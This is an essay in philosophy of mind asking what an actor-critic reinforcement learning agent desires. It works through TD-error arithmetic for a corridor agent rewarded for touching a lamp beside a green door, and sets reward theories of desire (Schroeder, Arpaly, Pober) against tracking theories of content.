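# What a reinforcement learning agent would want: desire content and the features its critic responds to

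## Actor-critic agents, reward theories of desire and the question of content

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total numerical reward. The agent acts on an *environment*, such as a video game or a simulated robot. Many agents have an *actor-critic* design: the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that human and animal desires are states of a reward-learning system with a similar design. If they are right, it makes sense to ask what an actor-critic agent desires, and the obvious place to look is the mechanism that produces its learning signal. That signal depends partly on the critic, which responds to features of the agent's input such as shapes, colours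 and backgrounds. It is unclear whether those features, or anything else, determine what the agent desires.

### The actor, the critic and the learning signal

At each moment the agent receives an *observation*, such as the pixels of a game screen. The actor, also called the policy, turns the observation into a probability for each available action. The agent takes one of these actions, and the environment returns a reward (a single number, often zero) and the next observation. Training aims to raise the *discounted return*, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 adds about 7.0 to the return if it arrives after 35 steps and about 6.0 if it arrives after 51. The *value function*, written V(s), gives the discounted return to expect from a situation s if the agent keeps acting as it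 does now.

The critic is a learned estimate of V. In a toy problem it could be a table with one entry per situation, but there are too many possible screens of pixels for a table, so a neural network estimates the value in two stages. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a *representation* first maps the observation to a list of numbers, the *features*, and a further piece of network, the *head*, turns the features into a single value. The features are learned in training rather than written by hand, and they come to carry whatever information helps the output. One feature may respond to the colour of a wall, another to the distance from an enemy, and a third to some mixture that has no name in English.

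The actor also needs features, and it can share the critic's or have its own. When they share, a common trunk processes the observation and feeds separate actor and critic heads. This saves computation, but according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor and the critic may then do better with different features and interfere with each other. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary assembly line on which an agent accepts or rejects parts one at a time. The actor's ideal features would distinguish only parts to accept from parts to reject. The critic must predict all future reward, so it also needs to track how many parts are left, which is irrelevant to judging the current part.

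Using separate networks for the actor and critic removes the conflict, but Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this change alone makes learning much worse, because the critic's training gives the actor's features denser and less noisy corrections than the actor's own training does. They therefore have the actor's network predict the advantage, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, rather than the value. The choice of architecture matters for questions about desire because, when the networks are separate, the features the critic responds to have no direct path to the agent's actions. They affect behaviour only during training, through the learning signal.

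That signal is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The first two terms give a new estimate of the value of s that takes the latest step into account, and the last term is the old estimate. A positive error means things turned out better than the critic's output implied, and a negative error means they turned out worse.

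The TD error trains both the critic and the actor. The chapter *Eligibility Traces* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook gives the critic's rule, which moves each weight in the value estimate in proportion to the TD error and to how much that weight contributed to recent estimates. In the simplest case, only the estimate for the situation the agent just left counts as recent. The actor in Raileanu and Fergus's agent learns from a sum of TD errors that starts when the agent acts. Each later error is shrunk by a factor of γλ per step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. This sum estimates the advantage of the action. A positive sum makes the action more probable in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less probable. Both papers work with PPO, a popular actor-critic algorithm that also limits how far any one update can shift the policy.

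### A lamp beside a green door

Consider an agent that moves through corridors and earns 10 for touching a lamp, which ends the episode. Nothing else earns anything. (The scheme resembles that of Ninja, one of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark that Raileanu and Fergus use, where the agent gets 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.) In every corridor of its training the lamp stands beside a green door. Late in training the agent rounds a bend and the door comes into view, with the lamp next to it. The critic's output rises from 6 to 7. No reward arrives. With γ at 0.99, the error is

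δ = 0 + 0.99 × 7 − 6 = 0.93

So the agent has a positive learning signal but no reward. Only the observation changed, and the critic, using its learned features, assigned the new observation a higher value.

The signal moves the critic's estimate for the stretch before the bend part of the way from 6 to 6.93, and it makes the actor more likely to take the step that brought the door into view. Earlier actions also receive credit. With λ at 0.95, a common setting, a step taken ten moves before the bend receives a credit of about 0.50 from this event.

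A jump of this size can occur even when the critic's estimates are accurate. Suppose that half the bends in training reveal a door and the other half only more corridor. If 6 is the right estimate before the bend, the view of bare corridor must be worth about 5.1, and seeing it produces an error of −0.93. The errors cancel on average, as they should for an accurate critic, and each reflects new information about future reward. By contrast, touching the lamp may produce no error. If the critic's estimate just before contact is already 10, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. In a well-trained agent, then, seeing the door can produce a learning signal even when receiving the reward does not.

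We also can't tell from the value 7 what raised it. Suppose a critic adds up weighted features, with one feature for green doors and one for lamps. It values a bare corridor at 6, so the door and lamp together must add 1. The weights could be 1 for the door and 0 for the lamp, 0 and 1, or a half each. Since door and lamp always appear together in training, all three critics give the same output for every training observation and hence the same TD errors. They differ in front of a green door with no lamp, which they value at 7, 6 and 6.5 respectively. If both weights start at zero, the textbook update rule will keep them equal, because it changes both by the same amount each time. A real network also has to learn its features, and it may end up with a good detector for one of the two objects and hardly any for the other.

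Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, note that psychologists distinguish rewards, which are objects or events that make an animal come back for more, from reward signals, which neurons produce. Reinforcement learning researchers use "reward" to mean the signal, a number whose source and meaning make no difference to the algorithm. In the corridor, touching the lamp is the event and 10 is the signal. Singh and colleagues also compare the value function to what psychologists call secondary reward, which is something that predicts reward and, through learning, comes to act as a reward itself. On this comparison, the door has become rewarding to the agent, at least for the purposes of learning. Singh and colleagues use "intrinsic reward" for the built-in kind of reward that drives curiosity and play, and the term has no close connection with intrinsic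 desire, which comes up below.

### Desire as a state of a reward system

People who want something tend to pursue it, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects, if any, is part of what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring p about. Other theories define desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness or the direction of attention. On holistic theories, a state is a desire if it has enough of these features.

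Schroeder and Arpaly define desire in terms of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) sets out their *reward theory of desire* before amending it. On this theory, to desire P intrinsically is to constitute P as a reward. A reward is whatever triggers the kind of learning that makes behaviour more likely when it has led to better results than expected. To desire P is therefore to be organised so that representing P contributes to a reward learning signal. This organisation persists when nothing activates it, as desires persist in sleep; Pober compares it to a light bulb that a representation of P can switch on. On this view, action and pleasure are normal effects of desire, not part of what it is. A desire for P may be *intrinsic*, for P's own sake; *instrumental*, for P as a means to something else; or a *realizer* desire, for P as an instance of something else. Schroeder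 and Arpaly's theory covers only intrinsic desires, because they think the other two kinds arise from intrinsic desires combined with beliefs.

Schroeder developed the theory from neuroscience, and in humans and other mammals he identifies the reward system with a dopamine circuit in the midbrain and basal ganglia. But the definition mentions only representation and learning, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes, it allows for desires in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. However, it makes it possible to ask what an artificial agent desires, since one can examine the corridor agent's learning signal without first deciding whether the agent feels anything.

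The same entry uses an example that helps distinguish the three kinds of desire. A man woken by a drunk in the street wants not to yell at him. If he wants this because the drunk might throw rocks at his window, the desire is instrumental. If he wants to be a civil person, and not yelling would be a way of being civil, it is a realizer desire. If the corridor agent intrinsically desires to touch lamps, a desire to walk down the corridor would be instrumental, and a desire to touch this particular lamp would be a realizer desire.

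The green door fits neither description, because reaching it does not cause the agent to touch a lamp and is not a way of touching one. The door is a sign that a lamp is near. In the vocabulary of conditioning it is a *cue*, something that predicts a reward without being the reward. Pober warns against equating cues with the objects of instrumental desires, and he gives cues a central place in his own revision of the theory. The corridor agent raises a further difficulty because it has no separate store of beliefs. A person drawn to green doors usually has a belief that explains the attraction ("that's where the lamps are") and would lose interest on losing the belief. The agent's nearest equivalent to that belief is the set of weights that turn a view of the door into a 7, and those weights are also the best candidate for the desire.

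### Content, error and the frog

The *content* of a desire is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. Everyday descriptions of desires don't fully specify their content. Someone who wants tea might want to have a cup or to drink one, soon or someday, and only some of these outcomes would satisfy her. But she can say which, or at least find out when the wrong one comes about, so there seems to be a fact about what she wants. A theory of content is supposed to explain what makes this a fact, including for creatures that cannot say what they want.

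Much of the difficulty is that a state that represents something must also be able to *misrepresent*, that is, to occur when the thing is absent. The crudest proposal, that a state represents whatever causes it, does not allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Her belief should be false, but on this proposal small foxes are among the causes of her state, so its content becomes "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The same reasoning turns every error into a correct report. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and any better theory needs a principle for separating the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger it.

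The standard test case is a frog. When a suitably small, dark, moving object crosses its field of view, a signal in its visual system triggers a dart of the tongue. In the pond where its ancestors lived, such objects were mostly flies, and the flies were food. The signal could mean that a fly is there, that food is there, or that a small, dark, moving thing is there. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, the signal is false on the first two readings and true on the third. An edible beetle would make the signal false if it means "fly" and true if it means "food". The frog's ordinary history does not settle which reading is correct, because it contains few cases in which the signal would be true on one reading and false on another. Philosophers with different theories of content have defended different readings.

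*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper on the same puzzle about a neuron that detects prey, gives a reason to think the question has an answer. If the neuron's activity had no determinate content, many states inside human brains, below the level of the whole person, would probably lack determinate content too, which fits poorly with the best theories in cognitive science. The paper also observes that people may disagree over whether the activity represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but are reluctant to concede that its content is indeterminate. That reluctance is weak evidence by itself.

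An unsatisfied desire is not a mistake in the way a false belief is. Nora may want tea and get none without having been wrong about anything. The corridor agent's critic seems to resemble both a belief and a desire. Its output is a prediction of reward and can be wrong, but changes in that output also drive the learning that, on the reward theory, desire consists in. Suppose the agent faces a green door with no lamp, and the critic's output rises to 7 as before. The prediction is wrong whatever the features mean, because no reward of 10 will follow. But there are two ways to describe the error. Either the agent's state represents a lamp that isn't there, or it correctly represents a green door and the critic overvalues green doors. The frog and the pellet raise the same problem, but here there is the further question of which description, if either, bears on what the agent wants.

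Does the corridor agent want the lamp, the door, the two together, the reward itself, or nothing determinate? Such agents are usually described as maximising reward, which suggests that this one wants the signal, the number 10. On Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, it wants whatever it is organised to treat as a reward when received. On Pober's revision, it wants whatever its reward system, prompted by cues, expects to be rewarding. On tracking theories of content, the answer depends on what the critic's features indicated during training, or had the function of indicating. Someone who distrusts the critic as a guide could instead infer the desire from where the agent goes once the lamp and door are in different places. A sceptic would deny that an agent this simple has any desires. It may also be that the agent has a desire, but that no fact about the agent makes "lamp" a better name for the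 desire's object than "door".

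## Reward theories: content from what triggers or predicts reward

If desire is a state of a reward-learning system, then whether the corridor agent wants the lamp or the door depends on what happens in that system when the learning signal arises. Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) presents a theory of this kind, and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which he wrote with Arpaly, develops it. The theory was meant for people and animals, and most of the evidence for it comes from brains.

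### The case for the reward system

Schroeder and Arpaly treat desire as chemists treat gold. People identified gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew its atomic structure, but the structure is what makes something gold, because it explains the colour and weight. People likewise identify desires by their effects on action, feeling and thought, and what produces those effects is an empirical question. Pober, who shares this approach, calls it *natural kindism*. It identifies desire with whatever in the brain plays the role we associate with desire.

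In mammals, the best candidate for the reward system is the dopamine system. *Can Machines Have Desires?* (Tan 2019), a senior thesis at Brown University, collects much of the evidence. Dopamine cells send signals to the parts of the brain that produce movement and pleasure. In severe Parkinson's disease, the cells that help produce movement die and the patient ends up paralysed, whatever she believes it would be best to do. In an experiment on rats, researchers played a tone and then stimulated the animals' dopamine cells. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised itself to pick up that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there. A single system thus seems to drive learning and to cause much of what we expect desires to cause.

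One could accept all this and still hold that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or to act, with dopamine as its usual cause. Tan challenges the pleasure theory with a study in which hospitalised heroin addicts could earn morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did so for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which gave them no pleasure and which they rated as worthless in separate testing, but not for salt water. The result is compatible with the action theory, since pressing a lever is an action. The usual counterexample to the action theory is Warren Quinn's imaginary Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but takes no pleasure in doing so and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, yet he doesn't seem to want the radios on.

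Pober mentions a harder version of the case, in which Radioman's reward system does produce a learning signal when he turns on a radio, and nothing else about him changes. The reward theory implies that this man wants to turn on radios. He is about as close as a human could come to the corridor agent, which has a learning signal and a habit but, as far as anyone can tell, no pleasure or reasons. Readers who think that even this Radioman wants nothing will probably think the same of the agent. Those who think he has a desire can then ask what determines its content.

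### Where a desire gets its content

On Schroeder's account, a desire gets its content from a capacity to represent. People can perceive, imagine and believe that P whether or not they want P, so they have a capacity to represent P, and the correct theory of content, whatever it is, will explain why that capacity represents P. When someone desires P, exercising the same capacity also contributes to a reward signal. In a passage Pober quotes, Schroeder concludes that a person can desire exactly those things she can perceive or believe.

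The reward theory identifies which capacity the desire uses, but we need a separate theory of content to determine what that capacity represents. In the corridor agent, we might learn from the reward theory that the desire uses a certain feature of the critic's network, but not whether that feature represents green doors, green rectangles or the nearness of lamps.

Even identifying the capacity can be hard. Arpaly and Schroeder describe Juan, an inexperienced dancer, who steps back as his partner approaches. She smiles, the dance continues smoothly, and Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal. They allow that the reward might be the smile or what the smile signifies. Pober suggests that Juan wants something else for its own sake, such as his partner's approval, and wants the smile as an instance of it. The sight of the smile triggers the signal on either account. To tell the accounts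 apart, we would need to know how Juan's reward system responds to approval without a smile, or to a smile he knows is sarcastic. The green door poses the same problem, since what it signifies may be the real object of desire.

The reward theory also allows people to be wrong about what they want. Pober imagines Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Her reward system produces a positive signal, so the theory, read literally, seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along. Pober offers a better answer on the theory's behalf, which is that Marge had always wanted something like food that tastes of chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. The content of her desire would then depend on the representation that actually triggers learning, even if she could never have named it.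 Schroeder welcomes the discovery of desires that nobody had suspected. This matters for artificial agents, whose features often have no English name. A reward theorist can't dismiss a desire for some mixture of greenness and corners just because it is strange.

### Three possible triggers in the corridor agent

In the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the trigger could be the external reward r, the change in the critic's output, or the features that produce this change.

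The outside reward seems the natural source of desire content. According to Pober, the brain's reward system simultaneously computes how much reward the animal is receiving and how much it can expect a moment later. Arpaly and Schroeder locate desires in the computation of received reward, which corresponds to r in the TD error. So on their theory the agent should want whatever it represents when r arrives.

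However, the agent can receive r without representing anything. An animal's reward system computes received reward from the animal's own representations of its body and surroundings. In the corridor, the game's program checks whether the agent is touching the lamp and, if so, sends it a 10, and it would do this even if the agent's screen had gone blank. A defender could count the program's check as part of the agent, as innate reward circuits are part of an animal. The check responds to lamps and not to doors, so the agent would then want to touch lamps. But its desires would depend on where we draw its boundary. Two copies of one trained network could want different things because one ran the check on its own chip and the other received the result from a simulator.

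The change in the critic's output takes place inside the agent, but if a rise from 6 to 7 represents anything, it represents that more reward lies ahead than before, not a lamp or a door. An agent that wanted this would want its prospects of reward to improve, and so would every other actor-critic agent in every other game. Some philosophers similarly think that all anyone wants for its own sake is pleasure. This view of the agent's desires isn't absurd, but it doesn't explain how the desires of an agent trained to find lamps differ from those of one trained to find keys.

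That leaves the features. Take the simple critic that values a bare corridor at 6 and adds a weight for a door and a weight for a lamp. When a feature with weight w comes into view, it contributes 0.99 × w to the error. The rest of the critic's estimate contributes 0.99 × 6 − 6 = −0.06. Three critics that give the same output throughout training then produce the same error at the bend from different parts:

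| Weights (door, lamp) | Contribution of the door | Contribution of the lamp | Contribution of the rest | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.93 |
| ½, ½ | 0.495 | 0.495 | −0.06 | 0.93 |

The argument for reading desires off the features starts from the claim that a desire takes its content from the capacity whose exercise contributes to the learning signal. Late in training, most of the informative part of that signal comes from the critic, because the critic already predicts the rewards. The critic's contribution comes from its features. So an agent with the weights 1 and 0 wants green doors, an agent with the weights 0 and 1 wants lamps, and an agent with equal weights wants both or some combination. On this view, which I will call the *feature view*, the critic's features determine which desires the agent has and where one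 desire stops and another starts.

Nobody seems to have defended the feature view outright. Arpaly and Schroeder would object to the step from r to the critic, since they treat expected reward as a prediction and deny that predictions are desires. Pober accepts that step but adds a condition that the critic's features may not meet. Tan's thesis bases desire content on r, though its argument supports the feature view equally well.

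### Tan's argument and the missing term

Tan's example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a pole stands on a cart and the program must push the cart one way or the other to keep the pole from falling. In Tan's description, the critic supplies an expected reward for each of the two pushes, V₁ and V₂, and the actor tends to choose the push with the higher one. After the push the program receives an actual reward r, and the error is

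δ = r − Vᵢ

where i is the push it chose. A positive error raises Vᵢ and makes the same push more likely in similar circumstances.

To have desires on the reward theory, the program must represent something as a reward. Tan relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of content to argue that the program's internal numbers represent something. Tan then argues from the order of a subtraction that the program treats r as a reward. The program subtracts Vᵢ from r, so a push that yields a higher r than expected becomes more likely. If it subtracted r from Vᵢ instead, it would learn to favour pushes that yield a lower r than expected. So r contributes to a positive learning signal, one that makes the program better at getting more of what produced the signal. Tan concludes that the program constitutes r as a reward and can plausibly have desires.

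This is a reasonable argument that r has the role of a reward, but it doesn't establish what the program wants. Tan treats r at one point as a representation of reward and at another as something the program constitutes as a reward. The program wants a number if r is the object of the desire, but if r is a representation, the program wants whatever r represents, perhaps an upright pole, since Tan describes keeping the pole up as the program's task. If someone altered the game to send a high r while the pole lay flat, only the desire for the number would be satisfied. Tan aimed to show that a machine could have desires at all, and doesn't choose between these contents in the thesis.

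Tan's formula also lacks the term γV(s′), the value of the next situation, and its Vᵢ estimates the reward for a single push. Tan describes r as feedback on whether the push left the pole more upright, and the short formula could work with such a reward. But Tan refers readers to the OpenAI Gym version of CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step until the episode ends, however badly the pole is leaning. With the short formula, the estimates for both pushes would settle at 1, the errors would fall to zero, and the program would never learn to prefer one push to the other.

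With the full TD error it can learn. Suppose the pole is well balanced and the program can expect 100 more steps. At γ = 0.99 this situation is worth about 63.4. A clumsy push leaves only five steps before the fall, a situation worth about 4.9. The error is

δ = 1 + 0.99 × 4.9 − 63.4 ≈ −57.5

A good push, which leaves 99 more steps, gives an error of about 0. The reward is 1 in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from the critic's response to the new position of the cart and pole.

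Restoring the term also changes what Tan's argument proves. The next situation's value enters the error with a plus sign, just as r does, and reversing that sign would make the program seek situations with a poor outlook. So by the order-of-subtraction test, the program treats a high value of the next situation as a reward, along with whatever features make that value high. In the corridor, the short formula would give no positive error at the sight of the door, because the reward on that step is always 0, while the full formula gives 0.93. Anyone who accepts Tan's reasoning about r therefore needs a further reason to exclude the door.

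### Preferences as the values of a critic

People working to align AI systems with human wishes have come closer to the feature view, partly for practical reasons. A critic is a small component with a single readable output. If an agent's preferences were its critic's values, one could in principle find the connections from a concept to that output and strengthen the ones people like.

One such proposal is that human preferences are the estimates of a critic in the brain, and that dopamine carries the critic's signal. On this proposal, a person who values freedom has a concept of freedom that her critic has learned to associate with future reward. The same is true of small practical aims, such as finishing one function of a larger program. They differ from grand values only in how much value the critic assigns them and in which contexts. This is nearly the feature view applied to people,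 although its defenders have in mind concepts like freedom, not the unnamed features of a network that takes game screens as input.

The standard objection is that heroin would greatly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that everyone prefers heroin. A person who has never tried it avoids it because of habits and plans learned from other experiences, which belong to the actor. Defenders of reward theories reply that when she thinks about taking heroin she also thinks about withdrawal and squalor, and her critic assigns that whole prospect a very low value. The objection may be about r, the reward she would get on taking heroin, and the reply about V, her present estimate of the prospect. Like the case of Marge's frog legs, this is a problem for theories that appeal to reward on receipt, but not for theories that appeal to the critic's current estimates.

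But the reply assumes that the critic affects the choice when the person decides, which it doesn't in an agent with separate networks. Equating preferences with critic values fits planning agents better. A planning agent uses a learned model of the world to imagine what would follow from each option, and picks the option whose imagined result has the highest learned value. On one account of such agents, their desires are whatever leads them to choose one available option over another. Learning then adjusts these desires to match the reward signal, without any access to what the agent's concepts mean. When a reward is larger than predicted, learning raises the value of whatever concepts were active at the time. The agent may end up wanting food, company or lamps, with little interest in the reward signal itself. In the corridor, the door and the lamp are both on the screen when things turn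 out better than predicted, so both would gain value. The feature view is more plausible for a planning agent than for the ordinary corridor agent, because the features that carry the learned value also steer what the planner does.

The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes an account, which it credits to Holton and Berridge, in which two systems form desires. The critic does the "liking" by estimating how good something is, and the actor does the "wanting" by adjusting behaviour. On this account, the critic would be the wrong place to look for what an agent wants. Tan uses Berridge's work to support a different arrangement. Berridge found that rats whose hypothalamus he stimulated would eat eagerly without the facial expressions that go with enjoying food. On Tan's reading, this wanting without liking contributes to learning from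 reward, which would put wanting close to the learning signal that the critic helps to compute. The distinction between liking and wanting is well supported in rats, but it can be mapped onto an actor and a critic in more than one way.

### Pober's revision

Pober thinks the original reward theory ties desire to the wrong moment. In his second example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. Since the bar produced no positive signal, the original theory seems to imply that Homer hadn't wanted it. Its defenders can say that he wanted a certain taste and falsely believed the bar would provide it. Pober admits this answer works, but he finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the bar, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them.

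His main argument is about timing and doesn't depend on these intuitions. A desire typically causes the actions that get the thing desired, so it has to be active before the thing arrives. The brain registers received reward only on arrival, but expected reward rises as soon as something suggests that the thing is on its way. On the light-bulb picture, an active desire is the standing desire switched on, so if the active desire is a rise in expected reward, the standing desire must belong to the same part of the system.

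Pober illustrates the shift in time with a monkey experiment by Schultz and colleagues (1992). When a light blinked, a monkey could get apple juice by pressing the left of two levers. In early trials the monkeys pressed erratically, and their dopamine cells fired when the juice came. Later they pressed the left lever every time, and the cells fired at the light instead of the juice. The corridor agent's errors follow the same pattern late in training, with 0.93 at the sight of the door and 0 at the lamp. Pober adds that even in the early trials the cells fired when the monkeys received the juice, before they drank it. He infers that the monkeys had tasted juice before and that its arrival already predicted the taste, much as a banana's yellow skin comes to predict its flavour.

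According to Pober, to desire P is for the organism's reward system to expect P to be rewarding. The state that realises this desire is a standing readiness to base a learning signal on representations of some Q, where Q is a cue for P. So the monkey wants juice, although by the end of training the light triggers the signal. Pober adds that the brain must associate Q with P, because otherwise it would make no sense to identify a desire for P with a response to Q.

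Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea of locating desires in expected reward because expected reward is a prediction, and predictions are true or false, while desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content. If I believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be, the content of both will turn out true or false. They differ in what I should do about a mismatch with the world. If I see clouds, I should give up the belief, but try to satisfy the desire, with a weather machine if I have one. If Pober is right, the critic's output could realise a desire even though it can be wrong.

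The two theories also differ over exaggerated predictions. Pober reports evidence that addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate how much reward the drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the extra motivation isn't part of the addict's desire and that this reduces the blame she deserves, whereas Pober's theory counts it as part of the desire. A critic that assigns 7 to a green door with no lamp behind it also overestimates. On the original theory, this is an error about how much reward is coming and isn't evidence of what the agent wants. On Pober's theory, it would count towards the strength of the agent's desire, provided there is something for the desire to be about.

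### Does the critic connect the door with the lamp?

The corridor agent has difficulty meeting Pober's condition about association. His theory separates what sets off the learning signal from what the desire is for, which the feature view treats as one thing. The door feature could therefore set off the signal while the lamp remained the object of the desire. The lamp feature is in the same position as the door feature, because seeing a lamp predicts touching it, as a banana's skin predicts its taste. On Pober's theory, the three critics in the table could all realise the same desire, to touch the lamp, in different ways. But this requires a link inside the agent from the door to the lamp, and the critic outputs only a single number.

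Suppose the critic has a door feature and a lamp feature, both with positive weights. Neither activates the other, so deleting the lamp feature would leave the door's effect on the output unchanged. If we loosened the condition to count two features as associated whenever both feed into the same value, every valued thing in the agent's world would be associated with every other, and the sight of a door would realise a desire for any of them. If the weights are instead 1 for the door and 0 for the lamp, the critic may not represent the lamp at all. The actor may well represent it, since it has to steer towards the lamp, but the actor and critic need not share features.

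Pober suggests in a footnote that a desire might not need a representation of P as one of its parts. It might instead get its content by being, metaphorically, a keyhole that only P fits. The critic responds to the door with a value of 7, which is the discounted value of a reward of 10 about 35 steps away. A lamp that gives a reward of 10 after 35 steps fits this response, but so does a key or a bell that gives the same reward after the same delay, and so does a steady stream of smaller rewards with the same discounted total. What fits therefore depends on the amount of discounted reward, not on whether a lamp provides it.

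An experiment could test whether an agent links the green door to the lamp. The agent first spends time in a bare room full of lamps, with no doors, where touching a lamp gives no reward. It then returns to a corridor and sees a green door. If the door makes the agent expect a lamp, and the agent has learned that lamps are now worthless, its response to the door should fall at once. The critic with the weights 1 and 0 will still give 7, unless the training in the bare room disturbs its door feature. It will lower its estimate only after the agent has walked past several green doors to lamps that give no reward. The dopamine recordings can't be used to tell whether an animal has such a link, since a learner with one number for each situation also shifts its response from the juice to the light. Monkeys very likely do associate the light with juice, but showing that takes other evidence.

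A planning agent would pass the test if its world model predicted a lamp when the agent saw the door, and the agent valued the door because of that prediction. Pober's theory then clearly implies that the agent wants the lamp. For an agent with only an actor and a critic, the theory as he states it yields no desire for the lamp. It yields no desire for the door either, because nothing identifies the door as what the agent expects to be rewarding.

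### Is learned value only borrowed?

A simpler objection to the feature view is that it seems to mistake the agent's sub-goals for its desires. The door is worth something to the agent only because lamps are. Psychologists would call the door a *secondary* reinforcer, whereas *primary* reinforcers, such as food, produce a reward signal innately. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, de Font-Reaulx (2026) uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The cheese produces a reward of 1, and the resulting error raises the value of the sound. The sound becomes a secondary reinforcer, as a $20 bill is for people, few of whom want the bill for its own sake. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), researchers designing learning systems commonly make the same distinction, treating highly rewarding states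 as end goals and states of high value as sub-goals.

The arithmetic of the TD error supports the complaint. Add up all the errors from some moment to the end of an episode, shrinking each by γ for every step of delay, which is the credit an action receives when λ is 1. Each later situation's value appears once with a plus sign, as the situation to come, and once with a minus sign, as the situation to leave. These terms cancel, and what remains is

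δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V(s₀)

So the credit depends on the rewards the agent receives and on the value of the situation it started from. A door feature with weight 1 adds 0.99 when the door appears, subtracts 0.01 for each step the door stays in view, and subtracts 1 when it disappears. The discounted sum is zero. Reinforcement learning researchers call such bonuses *potential-based shaping*. These bonuses can speed up learning by giving credit earlier, but they don't change which behaviour is best. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* attributes to Peter Dayan the idea that liking works in this way, as a quick first estimate of something's long-run worth.

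The cancellation is complete only when λ is 1. With λ at 0.95, the loss when the door disappears doesn't fully cancel the gain when it appeared. If the door stays in view for ten observations and no lamp turns up, the step that revealed the door keeps a credit of about 0.38, so the agent learns, slightly, to go and look at green doors. This won't last if training continues, because each door without a lamp also lowers the critic's estimate. If each one removed a tenth of the door's remaining value, about an eighth would be left after twenty. Touching a lamp gives a reward of 10 however many times the agent does it, which seems a good reason to regard the lamp as more basic than the door.

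The door is a cue and not a means, so it doesn't follow that the agent wants it instrumentally. On Pober's view a cue indicates a desire, which may be intrinsic, instrumental or of the realizer kind. So the objection can show at most that the response to the door indicates a desire for something else.

A more serious reply is that the objection has implausible consequences for people. If only innate reinforcers can be objects of intrinsic desire, then science and love are worth pursuing only as ways of getting food, sex and the like. De Font-Reaulx counts this as a familiar defect of hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the everyday example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake and was not born wanting that. Learned value must be able to turn into intrinsic desire somehow, and Pober grants that cues can come to be objects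 of intrinsic desire. But it is hard to say when this has happened. One natural test is whether the desire survives once the cue stops predicting anything. This would be informative in a person, but in an agent whose weights are frozen after training, every learned value survives, so the test would count all of them as intrinsic. It would count hardly any in an agent that continues to learn, because most would be unlearned.

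Some theorists respond by redefining reward as the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like a learning process, which would need some prior target to learn towards. He proposes that reward signals are evidence the brain uses to estimate a quantity he calls *basic value*, as it uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is. All of a person's motivations, innate or learned, are then estimates of the same quantity, and nothing has purely terminal or purely instrumental value. This would explain why someone can want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it contains, although its taste would produce the same signal as before.

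If he is right about people, the contrast between primary and secondary reward matters less than the objection assumes. But he also says that in a standard reinforcement learning agent, the number that teaches the agent is also the number it aims to maximise. The corridor agent doesn't estimate any further quantity that the 10 could be evidence of, so the objection still applies to it and implies that the agent wants whatever gives the 10, rather than the door. The critic's single output doesn't show whether that is a lamp, a key or a bell. The agent's training identifies it as lamps, because touching a lamp was rewarded and reaching a green door was not.

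## Tracking theories: content from what the features indicated in training

One family of theories holds that a state's content comes from its history, which for a learning agent includes its training. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) contains a version that suits learners particularly well. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and the pellets taste good, so it learns to peck when it is in a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The state comes to cause pecking partly because it occurs when red pellets are there. From then on, according to Dretske, the state represents red pellets and amounts to a belief that one is there.

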